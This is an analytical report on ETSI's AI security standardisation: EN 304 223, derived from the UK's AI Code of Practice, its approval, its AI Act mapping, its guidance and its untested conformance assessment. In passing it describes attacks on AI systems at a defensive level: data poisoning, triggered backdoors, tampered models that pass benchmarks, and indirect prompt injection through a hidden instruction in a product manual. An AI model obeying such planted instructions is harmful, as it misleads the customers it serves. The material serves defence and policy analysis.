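ETSI had been studying attacks on AI for more than five years when it published DSIT's requirements as a Technical Specification in April 2025. Its earlier publications covered poisoning, backdoors and model theft, but they consisted almost entirely of explanation and advice, with few requirements for a company to comply with.

### From industry group to committee

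In October 2019 ETSI launched an Industry Specification Group on Securing Artificial Intelligence. The founding members included BT, Huawei, Telefónica, the NCSC and the consultancy Cadzow Communications. ETSI (2019) gave the group three subjects: protecting AI from attack (the only one the Code covers), countering attackers who use AI, and using AI to improve defences.

The group's first chair, Alex Leadbeater, came from BT, and its first vice-chair, Kate Reed, came from the NCSC (ETSI, 2020). The NCSC therefore knew the group well long before it helped DSIT write the Code.

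ETSI replaced the group with a full Technical Committee in late 2023. ETSI (2023) explained that a committee, unlike an industry group, may work on subjects for which the European Commission has formally requested standards. ETSI hoped to contribute to standards for the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2, an EU law on the security of essential services.

At its first meeting, in December 2023, the committee elected Scott Cadzow of Cadzow Communications as chair and adopted 11 pieces of work, most of them inherited (ETSI (2023)). ETSI (2026) still listed him as chair, with George Sharkov, Alec Brusilovsky and Li Tieyan as vice-chairs. Li had also been a vice-chair of the old group, representing Huawei. Network operators, manufacturers, end users and governments take part. Their delegates represent their organisations, not their countries, and the committee normally decides by consensus.

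The change of status has made little difference to ETSI's role in standards for the AI Act. The Commission sent its request for standards to the other two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. ETSI was not invited to work on it, according to *A view from ETSI TC SAI* (Cadzow, 2025). ETSI can nominate experts to attend their joint committee's meetings but doesn't run the work.

The group's change to a Technical Committee mattered for the UK's plan because a Technical Committee can propose a European Standard. Under its old status, the group could publish only in its own name. Its first report, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2020), carries a disclaimer that it represents the views of the members who took part and not necessarily those of ETSI as a whole. If the group had kept that status, DSIT would have needed another ETSI committee to turn the Code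 into a European Standard.

### What the main documents contain

The committee published 16 documents between December 2023 and May 2025. The catalogue in *AI Act mapping and gap analysis to ETSI workplan* (ETSI, 2025) shows that many of them update the old group's reports.

| Subject | Old group's report | Committee's document |
|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | December 2020 | TR 104 221, January 2025 |
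| Mitigations | March 2021 | TR 104 222, July 2024 |
| Data supply chain | August 2021 | TR 104 048, January 2025 |
| Threat ontology | January 2022 | TS 104 050, March 2025 |
| Explicability and transparency | March 2023 | TS 104 224, March 2025 |
| Manipulated media | June 2023 | TR 104 062, July 2024 |
| Security testing | Draft only | TR 104 066, July 2024 |
| AI in telecoms | None | TR 104 051, 2025 |

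In the problem statement, ETSI lists what could threaten a machine-learning system's confidentiality, integrity or availability at each stage of its life. All three are at risk during training and deployment, while the main risk during data collection and preparation is to integrity. ETSI also distinguishes poisoning, in which the attacker acts only during training, from backdoors, in which the attacker must also supply a trigger later. Defenders who know what the trigger looks like therefore have a second chance to stop a backdoor attack.

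The 2025 edition is out of date in places. It doesn't mention prompt injection, and most of its examples date from 2016 to 2020. The chapter on real-world attacks mostly describes research demonstrations, such as a program that imitates a person's handwriting. ETSI concedes there that many theoretical attacks have never happened because attackers had no motive or stood to gain too little. DSIT's researchers also had difficulty finding real incidents.

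The threat ontology is more abstract. A taxonomy sorts threats into kinds. Data poisoning, for example, is a form of information corruption, which is a form of manipulation. An ontology also records how threats relate to each other. For instance, an attacker may need to intercept data to impersonate an authorised user, and then use that identity to corrupt other data. A retailer that mapped its threats this way might notice that stronger staff logins also protect its training data.

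ETSI limited the ontology to "weak AI", meaning software for specific, predefined reasoning tasks, because it thought anything close to independent sentience was probably decades away. This is a poor reason for the limit, because a chatbot that answers whatever customers type is not doing a predefined task and can be attacked without being sentient.

The report on the data supply chain reviews how developers obtain training data and which standards could help them trace it and keep it intact. ETSI counts feedback from users and other AI systems as part of the supply chain because developers can use it to retrain a model, so a retailer's old chats would be covered.

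ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024) surveys existing and potential defences and their limitations. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* (2024) covers the difficulties of testing AI and ways to overcome them. The problem statement describes adversarial testing, in which testers search for inputs that make a model fail, and formal verification, in which they try to prove that the model meets its specification. Because they cannot check every possible input, formal verification involves calculating bounds on the output for a whole range of inputs.

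The manipulated media report covers deepfakes in audio, video and text, and assesses technical and organisational measures to counter them. One danger is that a cloned voice could pass a bank's voice check. The telecoms report examines security and privacy problems specific to AI use in that industry.

The specification on explicability, which means being able to explain what a system does and why, asks for something more definite. It lists documentation that every system must have. For the hospital's summarising tool, the entries might look like this:

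| Required element | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| The system's purpose and the role of AI, in terms a layperson can follow | Summarises a patient's record before an appointment; a language model writes the summary |
| Each data source, and how to verify that it is authentic | Old clinic letters from the hospital's archive, checked against the archive's own list |
| The purpose of each source | Teaches the model how clinicians describe patients |
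| Who is liable for correcting or maintaining each part | The integrator for the model; the hospital for its records |

ETSI also strongly recommends documenting how the developer assessed the quality of the data.

### Requirements an organisation can claim to meet

Cadzow wanted a general set of security requirements before DSIT published its draft. In February 2024, three months before the Call for Views, *Current and Future Activities of ETSI TC SAI (Securing Artificial Intelligence)* (Cadzow, 2024) announced a plan to turn the NCSC's guidelines into a Technical Specification "(very) soon". ETSI might therefore have produced something similar without DSIT, but DSIT gave it a text that already had numbered provisions, named roles and comments from 123 respondents.

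Before April 2025, the explicability specification was the closest the committee had to a standard that an organisation could follow, and it covered documentation rather than defence. The UK text gave ETSI a baseline for securing a whole AI system. The retailer could now claim to meet that baseline or contractually require its supplier to meet it.

Cadzow also set out ETSI's criteria for a good requirement. A good requirement should be necessary, unambiguous, complete, precise, well structured, consistent with other requirements, and testable. He used these criteria to explain why ETSI would probably be unable to write requirements for ethics.

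Some of the Code's provisions also fail ETSI's tests. The duty to release hashes meets them well, because anyone can check whether a developer has published the hashes. But "proportionate" protection for model weights is ambiguous, and provisions 2.3 and 8.3 contradict each other. ETSI accepted this wording because it was adopting an existing text, but its own tests would have justified more editing.

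The Code overlaps with some of ETSI's earlier work and leaves out other parts of it.

| ETSI's earlier work | Nearest match in the Code |
|---|---|
| Attackers may work out whether a record was in the training data | Threat analysis should consider this (3.1), and developers should check outputs for leaks (9.4) |
| Changes to a deployed model need care | Developers should test major updates as new versions (11.2) |
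| User feedback is part of the data supply chain | The duty to record sources covers only public data (8.2) |
| Documentation must identify who is liable for each part | None |
| A system's records should make the reasons for its decisions clear | Operators must log actions (12.1), but not reasons |
| Hardware can protect models or expose them to attack | No specific provision |

The overlaps do not prove that DSIT drew on ETSI's reports, since academic papers had covered the same attacks.

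Naming the liable party is probably the most useful idea DSIT left out. The Code assigns duties to roles, so a hospital may still not know which company has to correct a fault in its tool. A list of names would settle this with little effort.

DSIT could also have made more use of ETSI's work on testing. It cut red teaming from the Code partly because there was no agreed international framework. Six months earlier, ETSI had published a 32-page Technical Report on security testing. The report is not an agreed framework, but DSIT could have recommended adversarial testing and referred readers to the report.

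On indirect prompt injection and disposal, the UK text was ahead of the problem statement. ETSI's account of the machine-learning lifecycle stops at updates.

### Comparing ETSI's work with the AI Act

In TR 104 065, published in May 2025, ETSI went through the AI Act article by article and noted which of its documents might help companies comply. The word "shall" appears 888 times in the Act, but ETSI found that few of these duties call for technical standards. Where they do, it identified several gaps in its own work:

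| Subject | Articles | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 14 | A settled approach to systems that act without a person approving each step |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 15 | Developed metrics; the explicability specification contains only an initial requirement |
| Monitoring and serious incidents | 72 and 73 | A common way to describe and share AI incidents, on which work was starting |
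| Keeping documentation for ten years | 18 | Anything specific to AI |

ETSI also asked its environmental engineering committee to take note of the Act's provisions on energy efficiency.

The report matches all thirteen principles of the UK text to articles of the Act. Principle 1, on staff awareness, corresponds mainly to Article 4 on AI literacy, and principle 3, on managing threats, to Article 9 on risk management. Cadzow told a workshop that ETSI's specification and other work map to most of the Act's requirements.

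A match between the standard and the EU AI Act means only that both texts deal with the same subject. For instance, ETSI matches principle 4 to Article 14. The article requires human oversight of high-risk systems, while four of the principle's five provisions are only recommendations. A hospital could follow the standard and still break the law. ETSI warns that conforming to a matched document does not guarantee compliance with the Act.

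Some of the matches are also very loose. ETSI lists 15 current documents and marks 8 of them as relevant to "all" of the Act. One of these is about hardware, although ETSI notes in the same entry that the Act has no specific hardware requirements. The gaps ETSI reports are more credible, since it had no obvious reason to exaggerate them.

### Incidents, hardware and agents

By mid-2026 the committee had filled some of these gaps. Its page on ETSI's website, *TC SAI*, lists security requirements for the computing platforms that run AI, a two-part document on reporting AI incidents, and a report on harm from generative AI.

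The incident documents define a common format for reporting incidents, called the AI Common Incident Expression. When Cadzow described the project in 2025, it also included a shared system for scoring incidents. If the retailer and twenty other companies reported false helpline numbers in the same format, an analyst could see that they were probably victims of one campaign. Such reports could also supply the evidence on real attacks that DSIT lacked in 2024. However, neither the format nor the Code requires anyone to report incidents.

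The platform requirements could help labs decide what protection for model weights is "proportionate". One option is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that other software on the machine cannot read. ETSI noted in the problem statement that this protects a system better than an ordinary graphics processor but may be slower.

In May 2025 Cadzow also listed a proposed privacy specification on how to ensure that data removed from an AI system cannot be recovered. The Code's principle on disposal does not solve that problem.

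The committee has done less on AI agents. The agents in its 2024 report on collaborative AI are mainly systems that learn together by exchanging models or knowledge, not assistants that send emails and book lorries. ETSI observed in TR 104 065 that the Act's rules on human oversight might keep some agents off the market. It suggested that functional safety, an engineering discipline for keeping systems safe when parts fail, might allow reasonable oversight without involving a person in every decision. Cadzow's 2025 list included a proposed report on this.

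ETSI does not appear to have started a separate standard for agents. Its security conference in October 2026 scheduled a talk, *EN 304 223* (Cadzow, 2026), on that standard as "the baseline for addressing agentic AI". The standard's limits on permissions suit agents, but it does not require a way to halt one.

The ITU has a more specific project, a report due in December 2027 on how to evaluate the security of AI agents. ITU's *Security evaluation methods for Artificial Intelligence agent* lists the project's supporters as China Telecom, China Mobile, the phone maker Vivo and CAICT, a Chinese research institute. ETSI's committee replied to the ITU's message about the project in March 2026.

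## From specification to European Standard, 2025

ETSI published DSIT's requirements twice in 2025, as a Technical Specification in April and as a European Standard in December. The second publication left all 72 provisions unchanged but raised their status, because national standards organisations voted on the text and have to adopt it.

### Committee approval and the national vote

A Technical Specification needs only the approval of the committee that wrote it. According to ETSI's *Standards making process*, ETSI staff then tidy and publish the text. ETSI's AI committee completed TS 104 223 on 15 April 2025, less than eleven weeks after DSIT published the Code.

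A European Standard takes longer than a specification. At least four ETSI members have to propose it. Once the committee has approved a draft, ETSI sends it to the national standards organisations, including the British Standards Institution for the UK. Each organisation has 90 days to consult people in its country and vote.

Countries' votes carry different weights, and a draft passes if it gets at least 71% of the weighted votes cast. Countries that don't vote have no effect on the result.

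The organisations can also comment. ETSI's *NSOs Guide* (2023) defines a technical comment as one that would add, remove or modify a provision, even implicitly. If an organisation submits one, the committee must meet to consider it. If the committee then changes the draft, the countries vote again over 60 days. ETSI keeps any technical comments from that second vote for a later edition.

ETSI released the draft of EN 304 223 on 8 September 2025 as version 2.0.0. The vote closed on 8 December, and ETSI adopted the standard the same day as version 2.1.1. The European Standard starts at version 2 because ETSI counts the Technical Specification as version 1.1.1.

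### Counting the provisions

Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain "shall" and 23 contain only "should". Four of the 49 (2.7, 3.1, 3.2 and 8.1) combine a requirement with a recommendation. The figures are the same for the Code and the Technical Specification.

DSIT had written in the Code that international frameworks differ on the stages of the AI lifecycle. ETSI added a note matching the Code's five phases to stages in ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI concepts and terms.

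| Phase | Stage in ISO/IEC 22989 | Provisions | With "shall" | Only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design (principles 1–4) | Design and development | 26 | 18 | 8 |
| Secure development (5–9) | Design and development | 31 | 22 | 9 |
| Secure deployment (10) | Deployment | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance (11–12) | Operations and monitoring | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Secure end of life (13) | Retirement | 2 | 2 | 0 |
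| Total | | 72 | 49 | 23 |

Nearly four-fifths of the provisions fall under design and development, and maintenance is the only phase in which most are recommendations. This breakdown somewhat overstates the emphasis on early work, because several "development" provisions also apply to a live system. Under provision 7.4, for instance, a retailer has to tell customers before it updates its chatbot's model.

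The match with ISO's lifecycle is rough. ISO has a separate inception stage, which would have suited provision 2.1 on deciding whether to create a system, and a separate verification and validation stage, which would have suited principle 9 on testing. A company that already organises its work by ISO's stages will have to decide for itself where some provisions belong.

When ETSI (2025) announced the specification, it described the provisions as 72 "trackable principles". Tracking them is useful, but a score out of 72 is not very informative. A supplier that meets 60 provisions may have missed 12 recommendations and still comply, or it may have missed 12 requirements. One provision can also contain several duties. Under provision 6.5, for example, an organisation has to create, test and maintain both an incident plan and a recovery plan.

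### What ETSI changed

ETSI changed the wording of only five of the Code's provisions, apart from spelling and numbering. It made all five changes in its April 2025 specification and kept them in the European Standard.

| Code provision | ETSI's change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7, outside providers | Replaces "this Code of Practice" with "the present document" | Providers should follow ETSI's text |
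| 5.4, sensitive data | Refers readers to clause 5.2.3 for details on securing data | That clause is about the supply chain |
| 5.4.1, checking data | Refers readers to clause 5.2.2 for open source | That clause is about infrastructure |
| 8.3, log of prompt changes | Replaces "may" with "can" | No change in meaning; in ETSI's drafting, "may" gives permission |
| 13.1, transferring models | Adds the missing word "against" | The explanation makes grammatical sense |

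The two clause numbers seem to be swapped. The infrastructure clause contains provisions on securing data, and a reader would expect the supply chain clause to cover open-source components, although it doesn't mention them by name.

ETSI changed the text around the provisions more than the provisions themselves. It kept 11 of the 15 terms in DSIT's glossary and added 8, including "AI system", which it defines as an engineered system that generates outputs such as forecasts or decisions for objectives set by humans. DSIT had defined AI more narrowly, in terms of tasks that typically require human intelligence. Under ETSI's definition, a spreadsheet that forecasts sales is arguably an AI system. Threat-modelling that spreadsheet for data poisoning would serve little purpose, so assessors will need to use their judgement.

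Other changes to the glossary are untidy. ETSI dropped "inference attack" and "explainability", although provision 3.1 still mentions membership inference and 4.2 still calls for explainable outputs. It kept DSIT's definition of "training", which involves showing a model labelled data. That doesn't fit the systems most readers will have in mind, large language models, which developers train mostly on unlabelled text. ETSI also added a broader definition of "model training" that does fit them.

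The most useful change between April and December was that ETSI stopped describing outside documents as necessary. The Technical Specification listed 21 of them as "necessary for the application" of the text, including a beta version of OpenAI's safety framework and both a draft from the US standards institute NIST and the final version that replaced it. No provision required companies to follow these documents, but a strict auditor could have asked a retailer to show that it had applied all 21. The European Standard lists 25 documents as background and states that none is required for conformance.

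ETSI also removed references to other British documents, so a company that reads only the European Standard gets DSIT's addendum without the software code it was meant to supplement. The company can find ordinary software standards elsewhere, but it will not learn from ETSI's text that it needs one.

ETSI's numbering may also confuse people who use both texts. The Code's provision 2.6 became 5.1.2-6, where 5.1.2 is the clause for the principle and 6 is the provision. Some numbers now have two meanings. In the Code, 5.4.2 is the provision on protecting model weights, but in the European Standard it is the clause containing all of principle 12, on monitoring, so a contract that cites "5.4.2" should name the document.

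### What international review contributed

Three months of consultation across Europe changed none of the standard's provisions. ETSI nevertheless described the text in its press release as "extensively reviewed" and said the national vote had given it "a broader international scope".

Probably no country proposed a formal change. The standard's history lists a single vote, and ETSI adopted the text on the day that vote closed. That left no time for the committee meeting that a technical comment would have required. The history does not give the result, so the draft may have passed unanimously or only just reached 71%.

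Reviewers may have left the text alone because others had already dealt with their concerns. Agencies from 18 countries had backed the NCSC's guidelines before DSIT turned them into a draft, and DSIT revised almost every provision after the 2024 consultation. The NCSC had also worked with ETSI's experts on AI security since 2019, so those experts may have raised their objections informally before DSIT finished the Code.

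But international participation in the consultation was limited. Of the 72 organisations that gave DSIT a location, 80% had their headquarters in the UK or North America, and about 14 were based elsewhere, including the rest of Europe. In *Polish presidency AI workshop*, Cadzow told a European audience that the specification was based on a public consultation "in the UK".

The mistakes in the final text suggest that few people abroad read it closely. The two wrong clause numbers and the definition of Affected Entities as those "not directly affected" by AI passed through both the committee and the national consultations. ETSI also still explains in the European Standard that it created the End-user group because of expectations in "the voluntary Code", without telling foreign readers that this is a British government document. Correcting a clause number would hardly have counted as a technical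 change, so reviewers could have asked for it without causing a second vote.

British reviewers had an extra opportunity to consider the draft. Hall reports that the AI Standards Hub, a UK initiative on AI standards, held an online session about it on 6 November 2025, attended by people from industry. She also writes that the European Standard translates principles into "clear, testable requirements", but the requirements come from the Code, so any such translation happened before the text reached ETSI.

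ETSI's members seem to have ratified a British text more than they developed one together. The text's main strengths, such as the limits on permissions in 2.6, did not need improving, but the vote is weak evidence that experts in other countries examined the requirements and found them sufficient. The specification was also less than five months old when the draft went out, so hardly anyone could have reported on using it. A revision after a few years of experience would give other countries a better chance to shape the content.

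### Adoption by national bodies

Every national standards organisation, including those that voted against the standard, had until 31 March 2026 to announce it and until 30 September to adopt it in place of any conflicting standard. They can adopt it by publishing the text or issuing a notice endorsing it. They may translate the text but not alter its technical content or restrict its use.

ETSI's standard took effect in Estonia on 31 December 2025, just over three weeks after the vote. Slovenia's standards institute published ETSI's text in English on 6 January 2026, with a Slovenian title and summary. Austria has adopted it too, according to AI Standards Hub's *OEVE/OENORM EN 304223 V2.1.1*.

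The UK's position is less clear. The British Standards Institution (BSI) had the same deadlines, but it does not appear to list a "BS EN 304 223" in its catalogue, although the Estonian catalogue includes the standard. BSI may have endorsed it by notice instead, which the rules allow. BSI's catalogue does contain a draft of a separate European standard on the subject, *BS EN 18282 Artificial intelligence* (2026).

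National organisations also accept what ETSI calls a standstill. From an early stage of the work until ETSI withdraws the standard, they normally may not publish a national standard that departs from it. For example, the British Standards Institution could not issue a stricter British version that requires red teaming. The rule applies only to national standards, so the government could still add that requirement to the Code, or Parliament could put it into law.

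### Why the standard is not law

Companies remain free to ignore the standard even after national adoption. A court might treat it as evidence of what careful organisations do, but its status as a European Standard does not oblige the court to.

The standard is not harmonised either. A harmonised standard starts with a formal request from the European Commission and gains its legal effect when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. ETSI's members proposed EN 304 223. According to its history, it went through the EN Approval Process, which ETSI defines as the process for adopting a "non-Harmonised Standard".

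The commercial site iTeh lists ETSI's April 2025 specification at a stage called "Citation in the OJ (auto-insert)", where OJ stands for the Official Journal. This could mislead buyers, because the label is not evidence that the Commission has cited the specification. It seems to be automatic, and the same entry wrongly gives the specification's status as "Not Published".

Harmonised status would also have reduced British influence. Only the standards bodies of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area vote on standards that the Commission requests, and the UK is not one of those countries. The British Standards Institution could vote on the text because the text went through ETSI's members instead, but that route could not give it any force under the AI Act.

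European Standard status also does not guarantee that a compliant system is secure. In ETSI's announcement of January 2026, the committee's chair said organisations could have "full confidence" in AI systems that are "secure by design". This claim goes too far, because it contradicts the warning in provision 3.4 about remaining risk, and ETSI disclaims liability for damages in the standard's opening pages.

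### The promised update of the Code

DSIT promised to update both the Code and the Guide to mirror ETSI's versions. By May 2026, five months after the vote, its web page recorded no update. The department was broken up in July, which has probably slowed the work.

The work involved can hardly explain the delay. An official would need to change five provisions, replace the glossary, add the note on ISO's lifecycle and revise the descriptions of the roles. The official should also leave out the two wrong clause numbers, even though an exact copy would include them, and ask ETSI to correct them in its next edition.

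The delay does little harm for now, because a company that meets every provision of the Code will meet nearly all of the European Standard. The main exception is a business that only maintains AI systems, which the Code may not cover. The delay would matter more if ETSI revised the standard, for example to cover AI agents. British companies that relied on the government's page would then unknowingly be following an outdated text.

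## Guidance and tests for applying the standard

Most provisions of EN 304 223 are a sentence or two long, so organisations depend on other documents to learn how to meet them and show that they have. ETSI has published a detailed guide to meeting the provisions but has apparently not finished the specification for testing whether an organisation meets them.

### What the Guide adds

According to the NCSC's slides, *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, the main request in the 2024 consultation was for more guidance on implementing the Code. DSIT commissioned John Sotiropoulos, a senior security architect at Kainos, to write the Guide. He also co-leads the software security group OWASP's list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. DSIT, the NCSC and the data protection regulator reviewed his drafts, and ETSI published its version, TR 104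 128, in May 2025.

The Guide has an entry for each of the 72 provisions, with the threat it addresses, one or more possible measures, and further reading. For most measures, ETSI explains what they would involve in four examples:

| Example | Who | System |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot app | A large enterprise, small retailer, hospital or local council | A chatbot that uses another company's language model through an API |
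| Fraud detection | A mid-size software company | A freely available model, trained further to spot suspicious payments |
| LLM platform | A technology company | A new model for text, audio and images, which other developers pay to use |
| Open-access LLM | A small organisation, such as a law firm or a rural development body | A freely available model for contracts, legal research or farming advice |

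The examples are most useful where a provision leaves out a number or a method. Provision 7.4 requires a retailer to announce model updates in advance but sets no notice period. ETSI suggests at least a month, with a preview for customers to test. Under provision 6.5, the retailer needs a recovery plan. ETSI suggests arranging a second model provider, or switching to pre-written answers if the first provider's model fails.

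The Guide is not binding, because it is a Technical Report and contains no requirements, and ETSI accepts that other measures may meet the same provision. However, ETSI treats the Guide's recommendations more strictly than the word "should" implies, and expects organisations to follow them unless they are inappropriate, for example because of the type of model. ETSI would therefore expect a retailer that tests its chatbot without independent testers to have a reason, and an assessor might well ask for it.

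The Guide doesn't always quote the provisions exactly. In its entry on provision 6.2, developers have to apply "appropriate controls" to an API, while the European Standard requires "controls". A company that checks itself only against the Guide might think it has more discretion than it does.

### One provision in four settings

Provision 7.1 requires developers and operators to "follow secure software supply chain processes", without explaining what these are. The Guide suggests three measures:

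| Example | Know where components come from | Fix known flaws | Follow a supply chain framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot app | List the software components and audit them periodically | Scan automatically; fix critical flaws within 48 hours, moderate ones within 14 days and low-risk ones within 30 | Use guidance such as the NCSC's to assess the model provider |
| Fraud detection | Also list what the model depends on, and check its documentation with a script | Also scan downloaded models for hidden code | Also check that training data from vendors is lawful and traceable |
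| LLM platform | Also list datasets and supporting models | As for fraud detection | Also adopt ISO 28000, a standard on security management |
| Open-access LLM | Agree rules for outside components; produce signed lists of software and model components | Scan models too; agree deadlines, with priority for the most serious flaws | Not applicable to small organisations, though they can consult the guidance |

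The measures differ mainly by type of system. The fraud detection company downloads a model, so it has to consider whether the file contains malicious code. The retailer never holds its provider's model, so it has no file to scan.

ETSI's guidance adjusts too little for an organisation's size. The chatbot example covers both a large enterprise and a small shop, but ETSI gives them the same measures. A shop with three employees is supposed to fix critical flaws within 48 hours, while a small developer of an open model can agree its own deadlines. The shop could reasonably choose a longer deadline for flaws that outsiders cannot reach, since provision 7.1 sets no deadline.

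Some of the Guide's examples are too lenient. Provision 7.2 allows an operator to use a poorly documented model if it can justify the choice, for example because no other supplier existed. In the Guide, the fraud detection company finds an undocumented model on a public website, and the developer cannot supply more details. The company adopts the model because it raises fewer false alarms than rival models, which helps the company sell its product.

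That is a much weaker reason than having no alternative. The company does take precautions, such as scanning the file, testing the model against attacks and trying it first on low-risk cases. It also hires former members of the model's development team to help with testing, which few companies could arrange. But Pallakonda and colleagues' tampered models scored normally on standard benchmarks, so a carefully hidden backdoor might pass all these checks undetected. If ETSI revises the Guide, it should replace this example with one in which the company decides not to use the model.

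### The report on generative AI

ETSI's AI committee published another Technical Report, TR 104 159, *Understanding and Preventing Harm from Generative AI*, in January 2026. It is mostly about harm that people do with AI or that AI causes without an attacker, both of which the Code excludes. It covers deepfakes, spam, malicious code, misinformation, invented facts, loss of confidentiality and copyright infringement. Its countermeasures are detection, enforcement, reporting and removal.

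The report also summarises laws and codes in nine countries and the EU, including the Code itself for the UK. In China, for example, providers have to label AI-generated content both visibly and in the file's metadata.

Only a few parts are relevant to a retailer trying to secure its chatbot, including the sections on direct and indirect prompt injection. Another section covers red teaming, which DSIT cut from the Code. ETSI discusses deliberate data poisoning in the chapter on intellectual property, and cites an article about artists who sabotage image generators in revenge. Such artists are worth adding to a threat model because they don't want to steal anything and may consider the attack justified.

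The report is less reliable as an introduction to the technology. ETSI describes generative AI as using two kinds of model, generative adversarial networks and diffusion models. This leaves out transformers, the design behind most large language models. ETSI also notes that the report's threats and mitigations apply to AI agents, because agents are an evolution of generative AI, but an agent needs limits on its actions as well.

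### A test specification still in draft

For testing, ETSI refers readers of the European Standard to TS 104 216, a specification on "conformance assessment" that is probably still a draft. ETSI wrote in December 2025 that TS 104 216 "provides guidance" on evaluating AI systems against the provisions, but a month later techUK described it as still in development. ETSI's *A world first* (2026), a May magazine article about the standard and its supporting documents, does not mention it.

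ETSI appears to have announced little about the draft beyond its title and purpose, so it is unclear who may carry out an assessment, what evidence they should collect for each provision, and how they should reach a verdict.

ETSI's test specification for connected devices, TS 103 701, is a likely model for testing against the AI standard. Under it, the manufacturer declares which provisions its device meets and describes how, and a tester checks both the description and the device. For a chatbot, the tester could compare the retailer's list of permissions with what the chatbot can do. However, the AI standard also covers internal practices, so testers would need methods that were less necessary for testing devices.

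| Method | Provisions it suits | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Look from outside | Vulnerability disclosure policy (6.4); hashes (8.1.2) | Whether anyone acts on reports |
| Read records | Asset inventory (5.1); sources of public training data (8.2) | Assets or sources that nobody recorded |
| Try the system | Permissions (2.6); logging (12.1) | Attacks that the tester did not think of |
| Ask staff to perform a task | Recovery plan (6.5) | How they would cope with a different incident |
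| Judge whether a measure is enough | Withstanding attacks (2.2); "proportionate" protection (5.4.2) | Nothing in particular, but assessors may disagree |

Until ETSI publishes its specification, anyone can assess a system by their own method. The retailer can assess itself, a customer can assess a supplier before signing a contract, or either can hire an outside firm. Even honest assessments may therefore give different results.

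The number of requirements makes this worse. Suppose one assessor has passed a supplier on all 49 provisions that contain a requirement, and a second assessor has a 95% chance of agreeing on each provision, independently of the others. The supplier then has only about an 8% chance of passing all 49 again. With 99% agreement, the chance is still only about 61%. In practice, disagreements would cluster around the vaguest provisions, so those most need detailed test instructions.

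ETSI also has to decide how one failed requirement affects the overall result. If a single failure fails the whole system, a supplier could fail because it forgot to publish a hash. If assessors award a percentage instead, a supplier could score 98% with a chatbot that can send any file to any address. It would be better to let suppliers correct minor failures by a deadline and to withhold a pass for failures that an attacker could use immediately.

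### A disclosure policy and a safe for model weights

Provision 6.4 is among the easiest to test. It requires developers and operators to "implement and publish a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy". An assessor can look for the retailer's policy online, check that anyone can read it without an account, and send a test report to the contact address. ETSI suggests that a policy include timelines for acknowledging and resolving reports. In the open-access example, the developer commits to responding within 48 hours, which an assessor could check by timing the reply to a test report.

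Even this test takes some judgement, because the policy has to be "clear". Suppose a researcher finds that a hidden instruction in a product manual makes the retailer's chatbot recommend a fake payment site. If the policy covers only "flaws in our website", the researcher may not know whether the retailer wants the report. An assessor could ask two or three outside researchers whether they would report the problem under that policy.

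Provision 5.4.2, on "proportionate" protection for model weights and confidential training data, is much harder to test. The Guide's entry for this provision contains no measures and refers readers back to the entry on sensitive data in general. That entry lists sensible measures, such as encryption, restricted access with a second login step, and alerts about unusual access.

ETSI's examples barely vary with the value of the model, though. ETSI gives the company with a new multimodal model the same advice on access controls as the mid-size fraud detection company. It mentions alerts for bulk downloads only in the example of the small organisation with an open model, although a company that sells access to secret weights has far more use for them. Elsewhere in the Guide, ETSI suggests that the LLM platform keep its weights in isolated storage, but it doesn't explain which models are valuable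 enough to need this.

In a hypothetical test of the integrator that trained a model on a hospital's clinic letters, an assessor confirms that the integrator encrypts the weights and finds that 12 employees can copy them, although only 4 need to. The assessor then copies a dummy file as large as the model to an outside server, and an alert goes off after six minutes.

A second assessor could confirm these facts and still reach a different verdict, because 5.4.2 does not specify the attacker. An assessor who worries mainly about outsiders might pass the integrator, while one who worries about bribed employees might fail it because of the eight unnecessary accounts.

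TS 104 216 could narrow this disagreement without changing the standard. If ETSI required developers to name the attackers they defend against, assessors could test the protections against that statement, then judge separately whether the statement was reasonable. Published examples of passes and failures would make that judgement more consistent. Some disagreement would remain, which is acceptable if the assessor's report explains the reasoning.

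### Certificates and the people who issue them

DSIT left certification to industry when it drafted the Code. It is unclear whether any product or organisation held a certificate against EN 304 223 by late 2026. Without a published test specification, such a certificate would depend on the certifier's own method. A buyer should ask which system and model version the certifier examined, which provisions it treated as not applicable, and whether it tested the system or only reviewed its documentation.

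Buyers could also mistake other credentials for evidence that a system meets the ETSI standard. The most established is certification against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations manage AI. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, checks whether certification bodies are competent to issue these certificates, and the British Standards Institution was the first to pass. UKAS has finished its pilot programme and still accepts applications from other certification bodies. A certificate shows that the retailer has a structured way of governing its AI, but not that its chatbot can resist a hidden instruction or has a limit on the refunds it gives.

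UKAS also hosts the AIQI Consortium's *ETSI EN 104 223 Course*, a self-paced course on the 13 principles and 72 provisions. The title mixes up the numbers of the Technical Specification, TS 104 223, and the European Standard, EN 304 223. An employer does not meet any of the requirements just because an employee completes the course.

The government has concentrated on the people who check AI systems. In September 2025 it published the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, a plan to develop the market for independent checks of these systems. An AI Assurance Consortium, chaired by BCS and supported by DSIT, followed in June 2026. According to Wired-Gov's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the consortium is due to produce a voluntary code of ethics for people who assess AI, a framework of the skills they need, and a map of the information they need from clients in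 its first year. These are meant to prepare for a professional certification scheme.

Starting with people makes sense while the tests are unsettled, because many of the standard's provisions depend on an assessor's judgement. The work on access to information may matter even more. Someone assessing the retailer's chatbot needs to know how the model provider tested its model, but the retailer may not have that information. If the provider refuses to share it, even a skilled assessor can do little more than record that it is missing.

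A certified assessor could still certify the retailer when it meets the standard only on paper. Many provisions call for a policy, plan or record, and a language model can now draft a convincing incident plan in minutes. If the assessor only reads the documents, the retailer may pass with a plan that none of its staff have seen. The retailer also chooses and pays the assessor, which gives the assessor a commercial reason to be lenient.

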